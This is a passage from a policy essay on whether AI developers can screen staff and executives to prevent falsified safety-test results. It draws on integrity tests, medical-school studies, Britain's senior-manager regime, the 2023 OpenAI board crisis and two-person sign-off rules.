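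A situational judgment test describes a problem and asks people to rate possible responses. De Leng, Stegers-Jager and colleagues built one for a Dutch medical school from interviews with nine people who assess students' professional behavior (*Integrity situational judgement test for medical school selection*, 2018). In one of its 57 scenarios, John learns that Mary has a stolen copy of next week's exam and has been selling it to other students. Test-takers rate how appropriate it would be for John to look at the exam because everyone would, to look and tell nobody, to refuse because he isn't entitled to see it, or to refuse and tell the teacher.

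The researchers gave the test to 402 prospective applicants, each of whom received about half the scenarios. Scores correlated at .37 with Honesty-Humility, −.34 with self-reported misconduct as a student and −.27 with a measure of workplace deviance adapted for students. They were almost uncorrelated with confidence in one's own ability, which suggests the test measures something more specific than a good opinion of oneself. People's ratings of the bad options were more informative than those of the good ones, perhaps because people agree more about what is wrong.

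These results are weak evidence that the test predicts later conduct, because participants described their own conduct at about the same time as they took the test, and de Leng and colleagues did not follow them afterward. The test also had no effect on admission, so participants had no reason to fake their answers. Long follow-up studies are possible. Lievens and Sackett (2012) followed 723 medical students in Belgium and found that a video-based situational test of interpersonal skills, taken at admission, predicted job performance nine years later, but that test did not measure honesty.

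An AI developer could turn the launch example into a scenario, but the engineer would probably give the right answer, because she knows a false pass is wrong. The test would be better at finding someone who has learned from a careless team that "finished" means half finished. But De Leng and colleagues scored people by how closely they matched the average rating of the other participants. At a company where most staff think skipping the last few tasks is fine, that method would give careful engineers the worst scores.

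References come from people who have watched the candidate work. The influential 1998 summary of hiring methods put their validity for predicting job performance at .26. Candidates usually choose their own referees, and many companies confirm only job titles and dates because they fear lawsuits. A former manager might also praise someone for always meeting deadlines without knowing how she met them. Specific questions, such as whether the candidate ever reported a mistake of her own that nobody else had noticed, are more likely to help.

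The best evidence for observing people directly comes from medicine. *Disciplinary Action by Medical Boards and Prior Behavior in Medical School* (Papadakis et al., 2005) compared 235 doctors disciplined by state medical boards with 469 who had not been disciplined and had graduated from the same schools at about the same time. About 39% of the disciplined doctors had a record of unprofessional behavior as students, compared with 19% of the others. Severe irresponsibility, such as repeatedly failing to attend or to follow up on patients' care, had the strongest link with later discipline.

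This is much closer to a safety shortcut than a questionnaire about theft is, but it still produces false positives. If boards eventually disciplined 100 of 10,000 doctors (1%), rejecting every student with such a record would have kept out about 39 of those 100, along with about 1,900 students who would never have been disciplined.

An AI developer could use a probation period to assess new staff without rejecting anyone on weak evidence. For the first six months, a new engineer might run safety tests but not approve the results, while a colleague compares her entries with the logs. If she recorded two unfinished tests as passed, the company would have evidence of the conduct it wants to prevent. A clean record would be weaker evidence of how she would act later, because she would know that a colleague was checking her work and might not yet have faced a tight launch deadline.

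### Who should be covered

The vetting proposals sort people mainly by access to models and infrastructure. That makes sense for preventing theft, but a person can greatly influence a safety test without access to the model. The middle column below applies Khawam and Schnabel's proposal to three jobs.

| Job | Likely vetting | Power over a safety test |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer who tests for dangerous capabilities | Travel, contacts and business ties abroad | Can record a false pass |
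| Engineer who can copy model weights | Detailed questionnaire, finances and continuous vetting | Often none |
| Launch head who never uses unreleased models | Immigration status and watch lists | Can waive the test or refuse a delay |

Screening for safety conduct would have to cover anyone who can record or approve test results, close alarms, alter logs or decide on releases, including contractors, as well as the executives who set launch dates and the bonuses tied to them. Screening receptionists or salespeople would add false positives and barely improve safety.

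Executives often escape screening because they control it. They hire the security staff, approve their budgets and can ignore their advice. In Huxiu's article, a recruiter of security chiefs says that security teams have no veto and that executives do what they want. A former head of security at the chip-equipment maker ASML guesses that 90% of companies ignore the risk of someone infiltrating their leadership. Both earn their living from security, so they may exaggerate, but their complaint is plausible.

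The leaders may also have different priorities from their advisers. According to AsiaOne, former OpenAI researcher Will DePue wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so tense. Founders are also hard to screen, because they were there before the company had any screening and the board may think it can't do without them.

### Britain's rules for senior bankers

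A British bank has to show that a candidate for a top post is "fit and proper", and a regulator has to approve the appointment. Both consider the person's honesty, integrity, reputation, competence and financial soundness. These checks are part of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which Parliament created after the 2008 financial crisis and a scandal over rigged interest rates. The regime began in 2016.

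Each year, banks themselves certify less senior staff who could do significant harm. Before hiring someone for a covered job, a bank has to obtain references for the past six years, and previous employers in the industry have to disclose certain breaches of conduct rules. An AI developer with access to such references might learn that an applicant had been caught falsifying a test elsewhere.

Under the regime, each senior manager also has a written statement of responsibilities, and the regulator can punish a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. If a launch head had to sign such a statement for dangerous-capability tests, they would have a personal reason to ask whether the tests were finished.

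There is little evidence of the regime's effect. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved individual behavior. But firms have an incentive to tell their regulator that its rules work, and there was no comparable group of British banks not subject to the rules. Nobody has separated the effect of screening managers from the effect of holding them responsible. Firms have also complained about delays and paperwork, and in 2025 the government consulted on loosening the rules.

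Approval does not guarantee good conduct. The regulators had approved Jes Staley as chief executive of Barclays when, in 2016, he tried to find out who had written an anonymous letter raising concerns about someone the bank had recently hired. They fined him about £642,000 in 2018 but let him stay in his post.

### The OpenAI board crisis of 2023

OpenAI's crisis in November 2023 showed how hard it can be to act on doubts about a leader. The company's nonprofit board removed Sam Altman as chief executive on November 17, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

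Accounts differ on how much safety concerns contributed to Altman's removal. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. A law firm that OpenAI hired to review the removal attributed it to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and found that Altman's conduct did not require it. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders can't easily weigh it against Toner's account.

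Whether or not the directors were right to fire Altman, they had better grounds than a screening score, because they had worked with him and could question him. They also had the legal power to dismiss him. They still could not keep him out against opposition from staff and investors, many of whom had money at stake in a planned share sale. Those opponents could have dismissed a poor integrity test result much more easily.

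An outside regulator would have been harder for employees to overrule. But it would have had to decide whether the evidence was strong enough to remove a popular leader, and a mistake could have damaged a company that had done nothing wrong. No frontier developer is known to face a rule like Britain's for its executives.

### A second sign-off

Some measures reduce shortcuts without anyone having to predict who will take them. One is a version of the military's two-person rule. In the launch example, a second engineer who had to open the log would see that the test was unfinished, whether his colleague was dishonest, exhausted or mistaken about the dashboard.

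A second sign-off does not have to be very good to do better than a weak screening test. In the company of 5,000 staff, replacing the 500 worst scorers removed only about 26 of the 500 corner-cutters. If each of the original 500 falsifies one record, a second sign-off has to stop only about one false record in 19 to match that. A sign-off that stops half of them would still let 250 through.

In a draft, Thiergart and colleagues propose dual authorization for critical operations involving the most sensitive models. They intend it to stop a single insider from stealing or sabotaging a model. A developer could also require two people to approve test results, which would stop a loyal employee in a hurry from cutting corners on them.

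A second signature can become a formality. Westbrook and colleagues (2021) observed more than 5,000 doses of medicine given to children in an Australian hospital. Nurses usually did the required second check, but the person checking had often already heard the first nurse's answer. Where the hospital required double-checking, it did not significantly reduce errors compared with checking by one nurse. The engineer's colleague should therefore read the log before he sees her conclusion. He should also come from outside the launch team, because someone who wants the same Thursday release has the same reason to approve it without checking carefully.

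Better still, software could block a pass on the unfinished test until every task has run. It can't as easily check whether an engineer has reviewed 400 of a model's answers, since she may open them all and read almost none. Airports have a similar problem with X-ray screeners, and some use software that inserts images of fake weapons into the scans of real bags. A developer could likewise mix in ten answers it knows are dangerous. A reviewer who reads every answer and spots 90% of the dangerous ones would find about nine of the ten, while an equally skilled reviewer who reads only one in five would find about two.

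None of this stops a launch head who openly waives the test. Preventing that requires the second signature to come from someone the launch head can't overrule or dismiss, such as a safety officer who reports to the board. Executives may resist this rule for the same reason they resist screening, but it can apply to them without proof of bad character.

### A study that could test the screens

Several developers could jointly study whether any screening tool predicts who will take safety shortcuts. New employees would take an integrity test, a situational judgment test and a structured interview in their first weeks. An independent university team would keep the scores secret from managers and from the auditors who judge later conduct.

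Over the next two years, the auditors would compare recorded test results with the logs. They would also mix answers they know are dangerous into the ones staff review. A reviewer could miss one through an honest error, so the auditors would also check how long reviewers spent on each answer. If an engineer certifies that she read 400 answers but the log shows she spent two seconds on each, she has knowingly made a false record.

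Delaney and colleagues suggest that developers report every case in which staff disregard security protocols, whether or not anyone finds malicious intent. These reports would add data on some well-meaning rule-breakers, but only those whom somebody noticed, and breaking a security rule is not the same as falsifying a safety test.

The number of people the study needs depends on how common the measured behavior is. The table shows how many are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true relationship at the usual 5% significance level, if scores have a correlation of .15 with the underlying tendency to cut corners.

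| What the auditors measure | Correlation they could expect to observe | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|
| A precise score for how much each person cuts corners | .15 | About 350 |
| An act that 10% of staff commit | .09 | About 1,000 |
| An act that 1% of staff commit | .04 | About 4,900 |

The first figure is a minimum because no audit would produce perfectly precise scores. If half the variation in the auditors' scores were noise, the study would need about 700 people. A few companies together could therefore study frequent, milder shortcuts, but a study of outright falsification could need most of the relevant staff in the industry.

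The same study could test working conditions. The companies could introduce second sign-offs in a randomly chosen half of their teams, and in the rest a year later. Researchers could compare the two groups during the first year to see whether the sign-offs prevented more shortcuts than rejecting the worst scorers would have. They should also record how close each entry was to a launch, because a test might predict shortcuts only when staff are under pressure.

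Relying on volunteers would weaken the study, since people who cut corners may decline to take part. The auditors could check for this by comparing the overall rate of false records among participants and non-participants, without naming anyone. The researchers also couldn't ethically let a company release a dangerous model based on a false record. They would have to count the record, report it immediately, and still keep the person's screening score secret.

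A negative result would also be useful. If a study of 1,000 people found a correlation of .02 between test scores and the auditors' measure, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −.04 to .08. The companies would know that the test was at best a very weak predictor of that measure, and could spend the money on checking the logs instead.
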